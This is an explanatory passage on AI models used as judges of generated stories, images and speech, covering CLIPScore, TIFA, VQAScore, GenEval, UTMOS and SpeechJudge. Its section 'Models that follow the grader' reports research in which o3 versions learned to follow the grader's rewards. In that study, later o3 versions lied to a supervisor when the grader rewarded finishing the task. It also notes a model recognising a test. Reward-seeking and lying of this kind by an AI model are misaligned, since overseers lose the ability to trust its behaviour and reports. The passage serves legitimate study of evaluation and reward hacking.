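Some evidence on ordinary stories supports him. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, readers without special training shared the model judges' preference for AI-written stories. Confusion about authorship doesn't fully explain this preference, since these readers correctly identified the author as human or AI 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the experts.

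However, the models distinguished less between different qualities than untrained readers did. Their ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for untrained readers. An untrained reader might find a nonsense sentence surprising but still rate it as ineffective, which a judge whose scores all rise and fall together is less likely to do.

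None of those stories was nonsense, so the comparison offers little evidence about Heilig's sentences. Showing his texts to a panel of readers would be a cheap and direct test of Shevlin's point. Even if people turned out to be just as easy to impress, they would still differ from a model in practice, because their tastes vary and a trick that works on some readers fails on others. A single model can judge millions of texts, and a trick that works on it once will probably keep working.

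### Was GPT-5 trained to please model judges?

Heilig suggests that GPT-5's training rewarded prose that other models rate highly, so it learned to write text that scores well with them but makes little sense to people. If so, GPT-5 was over-optimised for models' judgments of literary quality. He also warns that the preference for such prose could pass from one version to the next, since companies use models to judge the models they are developing.

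The ratings alone can't confirm this hypothesis, because they show what GPT models rate highly as judges, not why GPT-5 writes as it does. The models may instead have learned to associate obscure imagery with literary prestige from the text they were first trained on, or from human raters who liked ornate prose.

One way to separate these explanations is to test the same model at several stages of training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) did this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Mistral. Seven versions, from the raw model to the finished chatbot, wrote 1,389 very short stories. Raw models can't follow instructions, so the researchers showed each model two stories and a sentence about which was more creative that stopped just before the answer, A or B. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to A and B as the next word. The later stages of training made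 the models' writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences as judges towards predictable writing.

A model's writing can therefore change a lot while its preferences stay nearly the same. The result itself doesn't carry over to GPT-5, because these models are far smaller and Heilig's phrases are unpredictable, but the same method would work with his sentences. If the raw model already preferred the nonsense, later rewards could not have created that preference, although they might still have taught the model to write for it. If the preference appeared only after training with model judges, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

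A more direct test would be to examine the rewards themselves, which only OpenAI can do. It has already done this for a different habit: OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

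The researchers then compared outputs for the same task with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with the creatures higher. That reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, but as the creatures became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the setting. OpenAI attributes this to some outputs with goblins going back into later training data, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, even though OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality by then.

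The goblins show that a small quirk in one reward can change a model's style far beyond where that reward applies. OpenAI could use the same comparison to test Heilig's hypothesis, by taking pairs of stories written for the same request, one with pseudo-literary phrases and one without, and checking which the rewards used for GPT-5 scored higher. Researchers could also train two copies of a model, one on model judges' ratings and one on experienced editors' ratings, and count how often each produced nonsense.

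Any new test should use new phrases. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT called some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them, but his published examples may simply have ended up in the training data.

### Models that follow the grader

Training favours whatever scores well, so a model can over-optimise for a judge without knowing that the judge exists. A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

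The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's graders reward one behaviour and its leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same task and measured

gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the grader doesn't

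The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the leadership. Changing only the grader's preference was not enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law preferred a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Giving the two authorities opposing preferences removes that ambiguity. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the way users wanted.

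To check the method, they built one model to serve the grader, one to serve users and one to serve the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model served every time.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can finish the job only by breaking that promise.

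| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 points |

The later version lied when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It mostly kept its word when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour therefore depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises below what it had been without them, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

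The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the versions of o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat had an even stronger effect, raising the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

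Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to coding tasks, where training pressure is strong and clues about the grader are common. The o3 versions were also unfinished. So the study makes it more plausible that a model could learn to write for a literary judge, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 did. Researchers could use the same method to find out, with one set of documents in which graders reward ornate prose and readers want plain prose, and a second set in which those preferences are reversed.

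## VQAScore and GenEval: judging whether an image matches its prompt

People agree more about whether an image matches its prompt than about whether a story is creative. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), three people checked each of 7,742 AI-generated images against a simple prompt, and all three gave the same answer for 85% of the images. Human labels are therefore a fairly reliable standard, and researchers have used them to test several kinds of judge.

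### CLIPScore: comparing two vectors

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million images from the web with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the version used here), and another does the same for a text. Training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs in different ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a grade:

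CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's vector, v is the image's, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. In practice the cosine stays between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives a score between roughly 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.32 gives a score of 0.80.

The method was designed to grade captions of photographs, and it did that well. Its scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.51 with one set of expert ratings, compared with 0.32 for ROUGE, which, unlike this method, needed reference captions. Developers of image generators then used the same score to grade images.

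"A horse riding an astronaut" is a well-known hard prompt for image generators. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus showed four failed attempts at it by Google's Imagen, which could draw an astronaut riding a horse. A judge of such pictures has to tell who is riding whom, and CLIP is poor at this. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP photographs with two captions each, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It picked the right caption 61% of the time for verbs and 56% for spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

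They trace the problem to CLIP's training. A model can pick out the caption for a photograph of a grazing horse from among captions of unrelated photographs just by detecting a horse and some grass. Word order hardly matters for this task, and the models they tested could still match most captions to their images after the words were shuffled.

CLIP's image and text vectors may contain information that CLIP doesn't use when it compares them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with scenes of simple coloured shapes. A simple classifier could read an object's colour from the image vector 96% of the time and from the text vector every time. When CLIP compared the two vectors, it picked the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. Applying a single linear transformation to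 the text vectors improved the matching.

That experiment didn't cover relations like "riding", and for spatial relations the text vector seems to lose information. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that the vector holds less information about which relation a caption names than a simple count of how often each word appears in the caption. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that no system that compares one image vector with one text vector by their cosine can handle objects, attributes and relations all correctly. Most newer judges instead use a model that processes the image and text together.

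### TIFA and VQAScore on the same prompt

TIFA (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits the prompt into parts, much as FActScore splits a biography into claims. A language model, originally GPT-3, lists the prompt's elements and writes two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one multiple-choice. Another model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

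Suppose the prompt is "a horse riding an astronaut" and the picture wrongly shows an astronaut on a horse. The questions might be these:

| Question | Expected answer | Answer from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a horse? | Yes | Yes |
| What animal is in the picture? | Horse | Horse |
| Is there an astronaut? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the person's job? | Astronaut | Astronaut |
| Is the horse riding the astronaut? | Yes | No |
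| Who is riding? | The horse | The astronaut |

TIFA score = 4 / 6 = 67%

The picture gets two thirds of the marks even though it fails the prompt's main requirement, but the table shows exactly what is wrong.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduces VQAScore, which asks a model one question about an image, such as whether the figure shows "a horse riding an astronaut". The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes". If a wrong picture scores 0.15 and a correct one scores 0.85, the judge has separated them clearly, but a developer can't tell from the 0.15 what to fix.

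Hu and colleagues collected human ratings of 800 images. TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with those ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.64 on 3D objects and 0.49 on video, compared with 0.48 and 0.34 for CLIPScore.

The main measure for images is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 50%. The table also includes Winoground, a set of 400 cases, each with two images and two easily confused captions. A judge gets credit for a case only if it picks the right image for each caption and the right caption for each image. ImageReward and PickScore are models trained on people's preferences between images.

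| Judge | DrawBench (AUROC) | COCO-T2I (AUROC) | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 49.1% | 63.7% | 7.8% |
| PickScore | 72.3% | 61.5% | 6.8% |
| ImageReward | 70.4% | 77.0% | 12.8% |
| TIFA | 73.4% | 72.0% | 11.3% |
| VQAScore | 85.3% | 85.0% | 46.0% |
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| People | – | – | 85.5% |

Four of the judges scored worse than random guessing on Winoground. This can happen when a judge gives one caption or one image high scores no matter what it is paired with.

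VQAScore outperforms TIFA even when both use the same underlying model. With the model that Lin and colleagues trained, TIFA scored 16.0% on Winoground and VQAScore scored 46.0%. Lin and colleagues blame TIFA's generated questions, which can be nonsensical when a prompt is complicated. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sits happily, a method similar to TIFA asked "is the someone talking angrily?"

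Another cause is that models answer "yes" too often. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, answered "yes" to 80% of that method's Winoground questions whose correct answer was "no". Using the probability of "yes" as the score reduces this problem. If "yes" gets 0.95 for the right image and 0.70 for the wrong one, the model answers "yes" to both, but the right image still scores higher.

Developers can also use the score to choose among images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) generated nine images for each prompt and kept the one with the highest VQAScore, which raised people's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts.

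### GenEval and its drift from human judgment

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector and CLIP to check specific elements of an image, rather than asking open questions. Its 553 prompts follow fixed templates, such as "a photo of a red car and a blue bench". For that prompt, the detector looks for a car and a bench and marks their outlines. The program then crops each object, paints its background grey and has CLIP choose the colour from a list. For other prompts, it counts the detected objects or compares the positions of their centres. An image passes only if every element is right, and GenEval gives a reason for each failure, such as a missing bench.

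In 2023, GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 83% of 1,200 images, while people agreed with one another on 88%. CLIPScore matched people's verdicts on 80%, even with a pass mark tuned for each type of prompt. GenEval became a standard test, and developers often reported gains of two or three points on it.

Two years later, Kamath and colleagues compared its scores with the majority verdicts of their three annotators. The table shows six of the eight image models, roughly from oldest to newest, with prompts as originally written. (Small mismatches come from rounding.)

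| Image model | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

The gap averages about 12 points for the four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art, which are the last three in the table and Flux.1-dev. (The paper's text gives 11.0, but its figures average 11.9.) People also ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. The test had little room left to measure progress, since Gemini scored 96.7% when people judged its images and a language model had first expanded the prompts.

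Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval uses a detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised a table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated in this style, but it labelled one of Bagel's tables as a bench.

Part of the growing gap, though, would have appeared even if the detector had stayed equally accurate. Suppose it misjudges a share e of correct images and the same share of incorrect ones, and people accept a share h of all images. Then

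human score − GenEval score = e × (2h − 1)

False passes and false fails cancel out for a weak generator, because about half its images are wrong. A strong generator gets nearly every image right, so nearly every grading mistake is a false fail. If the error rate e is 0.17, the rate of disagreement with people in 2023, the formula gives a gap of −2.6 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 14.7 for Gemini. If e is 0.09, the rate on images where the 2023 annotators were unanimous, it gives 7.8 for Gemini. A constant error rate could therefore explain between just under half and most of Gemini's 17.7-point gap, and all of Bagel's and Qwen-Image's gaps.

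A separate experiment in the same study gives better evidence that judges get worse on newer images. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, and calculated the AUROC for each image generator. AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the images are correct, so the arithmetic above can't affect it. Each version did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones.

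Either way, a validation result becomes outdated as generators improve. GenEval's 83% came from a mix of good and bad images from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well GenEval judges a generator that is right more than 90% of the time. In Gemini's case, GenEval failed about 25% of the images while people rejected only 7%, so roughly 70% or more of the failures were GenEval's mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) found something similar for a newer system. GenEval had failed 227 of that system's images, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the prompt. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, and the audit left out the images that GenEval had passed, but the figure is consistent with the human study.

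Trained judges of maths answers likewise lost accuracy when newer models wrote the answers. A developer who relies on such a judge should collect new human labels on outputs from the newest generators, especially on images that the judge marks as not matching their prompts.

### The repair: harder prompts and softer scores

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People judged 85% of the atoms correct in the best generator's images, but only 36% of those images were right in every detail, so there is room to measure progress again.

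The new judge, Soft-TIFA, combines the two earlier methods. It uses a template to produce one question per atom, which prevents the nonsense questions, and records the probability of each expected answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of correct atoms. The geometric mean scores the whole prompt, and a single low probability pulls it down sharply.

For the astronaut wrongly sitting on the horse, the probabilities might be 0.98 for the horse, 0.98 for the astronaut and 0.10 for the riding:

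arithmetic mean = (0.98 + 0.98 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.69

geometric mean = (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.10)^(1/3) = 0.46

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA, with Qwen3-VL answering the questions, reached an AUROC of 94.5% against human verdicts, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. This modest lead comes mostly from images made with expanded prompts. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on generators newer than the judge. Kamath and colleagues suggest that narrow questions are less sensitive to changes in how images look, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period.

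Soft-TIFA's geometric score can overstate how often images fully match their prompts. People judged 31.0% of Gemini's images fully correct, but its average geometric score was 44.6%. An image that fails part of its prompt can still earn a substantial score, as in the astronaut example, where a completely failed relation left a score of 0.46. The arithmetic version was much closer to the human figure for atoms, at 82.8% against 84.4%. For whole prompts, Soft-TIFA is therefore better suited to ranking generators than to estimating how often they succeed, although its ranking also differed from people's, placing Flux.1-dev sixth instead of fourth.

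One inexpensive precaution is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from both the official Qwen judge and InternVL3.5, which answers the same questions. An improvement that appears under only one judge may come from that judge's errors.

### Beauty, originality and whose taste

All of these judges are designed to ignore image quality, so a blurry, ugly picture of a horse on an astronaut's back can earn full marks for a prompt that asks for one. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators separately whether each image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that poor drawing would not affect the first answer. Lin and colleagues list aesthetics among the things VQAScore doesn't measure.

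These tests are even less suited to judging originality. An unusual composition doesn't raise the score, and it could lower a GenEval score if the detector fails to recognise an object. The older Fréchet Inception Distance, which many papers use to measure image quality, compares a batch of generated images with a set of reference images. It gives better scores to batches that resemble the reference set, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding originality.

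Preference models such as ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series (including HPSv2 and HPSv3) are meant to measure an image's overall appeal. Annotators compare or rank two or more images made from the same prompt, and a vision-language model trains on the results in the same way as a reward model for text. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the resulting score mixes beauty, realism and prompt matching, so a low score doesn't show which was lacking.

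A score that combines visual appeal with prompt match can hide serious mistakes. On Winoground, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all scored below random chance, with HPSv2 at only 4.0%. A developer who relied on one of these scores alone could choose an attractive image of the wrong scene.

The scores also reflect the taste of the people who made the comparisons, including their views on what makes a picture attractive and how much a missing detail matters. Lin and colleagues found so many unreliable labels and so much sexual or otherwise unsuitable content in the test set of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, that they picked out 100 clean examples by hand. VQAScore matched people's choices on 84% of these and PickScore on 70%. The exact gap is uncertain with only 100 pairs, and the selection may have favoured pairs in which one image clearly matched the prompt better. Experts and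 ordinary readers had opposite preferences for short stories, and illustrators might well disagree with a preference model in the same way.

*DynEval* (2026) presents a judge that grades prompt matching and image quality together, trained on 250,000 samples without human ratings. In its published examples, the judge's scores are closer to people's than those of GenEval or TIFA. But the examples were chosen to show the older methods failing, so they are weak evidence of how often the new judge is better. The scores also still depend on taste, even without human ratings, because the training samples have to define what counts as good quality.

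### Errors of perception

VQAScore and its successors depend on a general vision-language model to identify what is in the picture. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such models use what they can see when they act as judges, in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges graded written answers to questions about an image. Each test paired a correct answer with a copy in which one visual detail, such as a colour, number or position, was wrong but the reasoning remained plausible. The researchers also asked the judge about that detail directly.

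| Judge | Failed to prefer the correct answer | Also got the direct question wrong | Got the direct question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after retraining | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of the errors, the judge could identify the detail when asked but didn't use it in its verdict. Park and colleagues call the whole pattern "perceptual judgment bias". When they damaged the reasoning as well as the visual detail, the judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time, so a large part of their apparent skill came from spotting bad arguments. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a related "informativeness bias", in which judges rely too much on the text and overrate answers that seem informative.

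The retraining used about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a copy with a visual error and a copy with both kinds of error. The judge earned the full reward for ranking them in that order and less for any other order. This cut the errors in the table by well over a third. But Flex-Judge's general agreement with people on pairs of answers rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%, excluding ties, so misperception was probably only one of several reasons it disagreed with them.

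Both judges are small, and they graded text about images rather than generated images, so their error rates don't carry over directly to VQAScore or Soft-TIFA. The risk is similar, though, because those judges also see a prompt describing what the picture should contain. LLaVA-1.5's tendency to answer "yes" is what one would expect from a model that relies too heavily on the text. Newer models don't always err in that direction, and Kamath and colleagues found that their judges were stricter than people about verbs such as "chasing".

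The wording of the questions may help a judge grade more accurately. "Are there three dogs?" suggests an answer, while "How many dogs are there?" requires the model to get the number from the image. TIFA uses both kinds, so if a judge answers "yes" to the first and "two" to the second, at least one answer must be wrong.

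## SpeechJudge: rating synthetic speech

A text-to-speech system can pronounce every word correctly and still sound robotic, so developers have traditionally asked listeners to judge its speech. Two kinds of model now stand in for the listeners. Specialised predictors estimate the score people would give a recording, and general audio models judge recordings from a prompt, much as language models judge text.

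### The mean opinion score

In the standard listening test, listeners hear clips one at a time and rate each from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A clip's mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of its ratings, so ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5 give a MOS of 4.0. Some listeners are harsher than others. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) corrects for this by calculating the average difference between each listener's ratings and other listeners' ratings of the same clips, then subtracting it from that listener's ratings.

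This correction doesn't help when the whole panel shifts its standards. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) builds on a listening test of 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from over a decade of research. New listeners rated only the top half, and other groups rated smaller and smaller selections, down to the 11 best. In the original test, no clip from those 11 got a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, many clips did, and one system's score fell by 1.28 points. Each system had more than 300 ratings in both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain much of that drop.

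Scores of 4.2 in one test and 4.0 in another therefore don't show which system is better. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesis system that scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests also used different listeners and sentences, so the range of clips may explain only part of the difference.

The ranking of the 11 best systems also changed, and its Spearman correlation with their original ranking was only 0.31. Of the 55 possible pairs, two showed statistically significant differences in the original test and 25 did in the narrow test. A test that mixes very good and very bad systems is poor at separating the best ones.

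### Models that predict listeners' scores

*UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-known predictors. It takes a clip's sound wave and needs no human recording for comparison. A network already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech turns each short slice of sound into features. Further layers score each slice, and the average is the clip's predicted score.

UTMOS learns from individual ratings together with the identity of each listener, which lets it allow for harsh and lenient ones. For a new clip, it predicts the score of an artificial "mean listener". Training also penalises mistakes about the difference between two clips:

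penalty = max(0, |d − d̂| − α)

Here d is the difference between the clips' human scores, d̂ is the difference between their predicted scores, and α is a tolerance equal to one point on the five-point scale. If people gave two clips 4 and 2 and the model gives both a 3, its error in the difference is two points, and it is penalized only for the one point beyond the tolerance. The final system combines up to 17 such networks with 48 simpler models.

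NISQA, from 2021, is an older predictor that also works from the recording alone. It learned from crowdsourced ratings and estimates several dimensions of quality.

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition for such predictors, began after NISQA's release. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) report in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* that 22 teams took part. The main track used English clips from the 187 sources that Cooper and Yamagishi later retested, and a second track used Chinese speech with only 136 labelled training clips. The best system-level Spearman correlations with listeners' ratings were 0.939 in English and 0.979 in Chinese, compared with 0.921 and 0.975 for a simple baseline. UTMOS came first on several measures in both tracks, but the margins were small.

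These correlations are for whole systems, where errors on single clips partly cancel out. The wide range of quality among the systems also raised the correlations. Every team found poor systems easy to score and good and middling ones harder. The human ratings used to train the models barely separated the best systems.

### New voices, languages and systems

In the English track, 16 of 21 teams made significantly larger errors on ratings from listeners who were not in the training data. Six teams did so on speech from a new speaker, but the test included only one such speaker. No team did significantly worse on new synthesis systems, but these came from the same listening test as the training data. In the Chinese track, new systems were harder for four of 15 teams.

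In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave teams no labelled data from the target tests. Scores for one of the two sets of French speech were much easier to predict than scores for the other. Most teams could not do consistently well across all tracks with the same model, and *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) concludes that general-purpose prediction remained an open problem.

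*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested UTMOS on pairs of clips in three languages. UTMOS picked the clip that people had rated higher in 77.5% of English pairs, 71.5% of Mandarin pairs and 53.5% of Thai pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The drop may not be due to language alone, because people rated the Thai clips for accurate pronunciation and the English clips for naturalness. Even in English, predictors are poor at detecting mispronounced words.

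### SpeechJudge's human comparisons

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on more recent synthesis systems. Six systems generated 99,000 pairs of clips, each pair from the same Chinese, English or mixed text. Sixty-nine trained annotators in China chose the more natural clip or called a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed.

All the annotators agreed on only 51% of the pairs. Three people gave three different answers on 12%. Agreement was lower when the systems imitated expressive voices, such as whispers, accents and video game characters.

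For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs on which everyone had agreed that one clip was better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose that clip.

| Judge | Regular voices | Expressive voices | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 54.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 62.0 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 71.5 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5 | 66.2 | 69.1 |
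| Trained reward model | 77.5 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 79.0 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM, majority of 10 runs | 80.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 |

UTMOS did barely better than guessing. It was trained on speech from older systems, so its errors may have grown as synthesis improved, as happened with image judges. But comparing this result with its VoiceMOS results exaggerates the decline, because choosing between two good clips is much harder than ranking systems of very different quality.

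The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was wrong on nearly a third of the pairs that all the human raters agreed on. It would probably do worse on the full set, which includes the pairs they disagreed on.

SpeechJudge-GRM starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the training pairs and explained its reasoning. Qwen learned to imitate Gemini's answers on the pairs where Gemini agreed with people. It then trained on the remaining pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the clip people preferred and −1 otherwise.

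This raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.6% to 77.2%. A plain reward model trained on the same human labels reached 72.7%, so the labels account for most of the gain. The rest may come from the written reasoning or from comparing the clips directly, since SpeechJudge-GRM receives both clips together while the reward model scores each one separately.

The test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, which favours the trained judges. On *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which covers qualities such as speaking style, rate and emphasis, SpeechJudge's accuracy differed by an average of 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second. It was trained to judge naturalness, which may not prepare it for narrower questions. Zhang and colleagues found that it can overrate clean but robotic speech when comparing it with lively, slightly noisy speech.

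The practical benefit was modest. When the judge picked the best of 100 clips of the same text, listeners preferred its pick to a random clip 43% of the time and preferred the random clip 30% of the time.

### Emotion, emphasis and difficult text

A synthetic voice can sound natural and still read a sad line cheerfully or stress the wrong word. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 difficult texts, with sudden changes of emotion, emphasis in capital letters, strings of questions, and items such as web addresses and formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each text with recordings from the tested system and a baseline system, in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each tie counts as half a win in the system's win rate.

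Eight people compared 512 pairs of clips from eight systems. Gemini's ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with theirs. A judge would get the same figure if it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Qwen 2.5 Omni reached 0.881, even though Manku and colleagues describe its verdicts as close to random. A judge that is only slightly better than chance can still rank very unequal systems well if it compares enough clips, so a high correlation is weak evidence that its single verdicts are reliable. Gemini also sometimes reported pronunciation mistakes that weren't there.

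Predicted listener scores ranked the systems differently from the comparisons. Deepgram's Aura-2 had the highest predicted mean opinion score (MOS), 4.33, but won only 32% of its comparisons. GPT-4o Audio with its "Ballad" voice had a predicted MOS of 3.83 but won 65% overall and 89% on emotional texts.

Developers already advertise such win rates. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) reports an 81.9% win rate for Fish Audio's own system, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but Gemini 3 Pro had first rewritten all the texts. In a test by Manku and colleagues, having a language model rewrite symbols and numbers as words before synthesis raised one system's win rate on hard pronunciation from 52% to 77%.

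*DRAMA-Eval* (2026) tested a judge on conversations between several speakers and reports 66% to 82% agreement with the majority of human raters, depending on the quality being rated. This measure gives half credit when only the judge or only the human majority calls a tie, so a judge that always called a tie would score at least 50%.

### Loudness, wording and position

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one feature of a clip at a time and tested six judges, including SpeechJudge and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the five judges that compare pairs preferred the changed clip, with ties counted as half.

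| Change | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Wordier text with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Listeners favored louder clips at least as much as the judges did. This preference is still a flaw in a judge, because a developer could raise their score by turning up the volume. Setting all clips to the same loudness removes the problem.

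The judges' preference for wordier speech is more of a problem, since human listeners hardly shared it. It resembles the length bias of text judges, but duration wasn't the cause. When Huo and colleagues lengthened the concise clip by adding silence or repeating it, the judges slightly preferred the unaltered clip. The human figures come from only 15 listeners and 60 pairs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

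The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict. *REAL* (2026) tries to address this kind of weakness by training a judge on reports that refer to specific moments in the recording.

Position bias can be severe. When Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders 49% of the time. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 60 pairs of clips whose human scores differed by at least one point. The newer GPT-Audio chose the same position in both orders for 76% of the pairs and picked the better clip only 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose the same position for 42% of the pairs and picked the better clip 69% of the time.

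Scores also depend on whether the clips are joined into one file or supplied separately. Gemini 3 Flash identified which of two clips had the same speaker as a reference recording 88% of the time when all the clips were in one file. With separate files, it always chose the clip in the same position and scored 50%. Park and colleagues write that format matters for one judge, GPT-Audio, but this change in Gemini's score is larger than any they report for GPT-Audio.

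### What the judges hear and what they read

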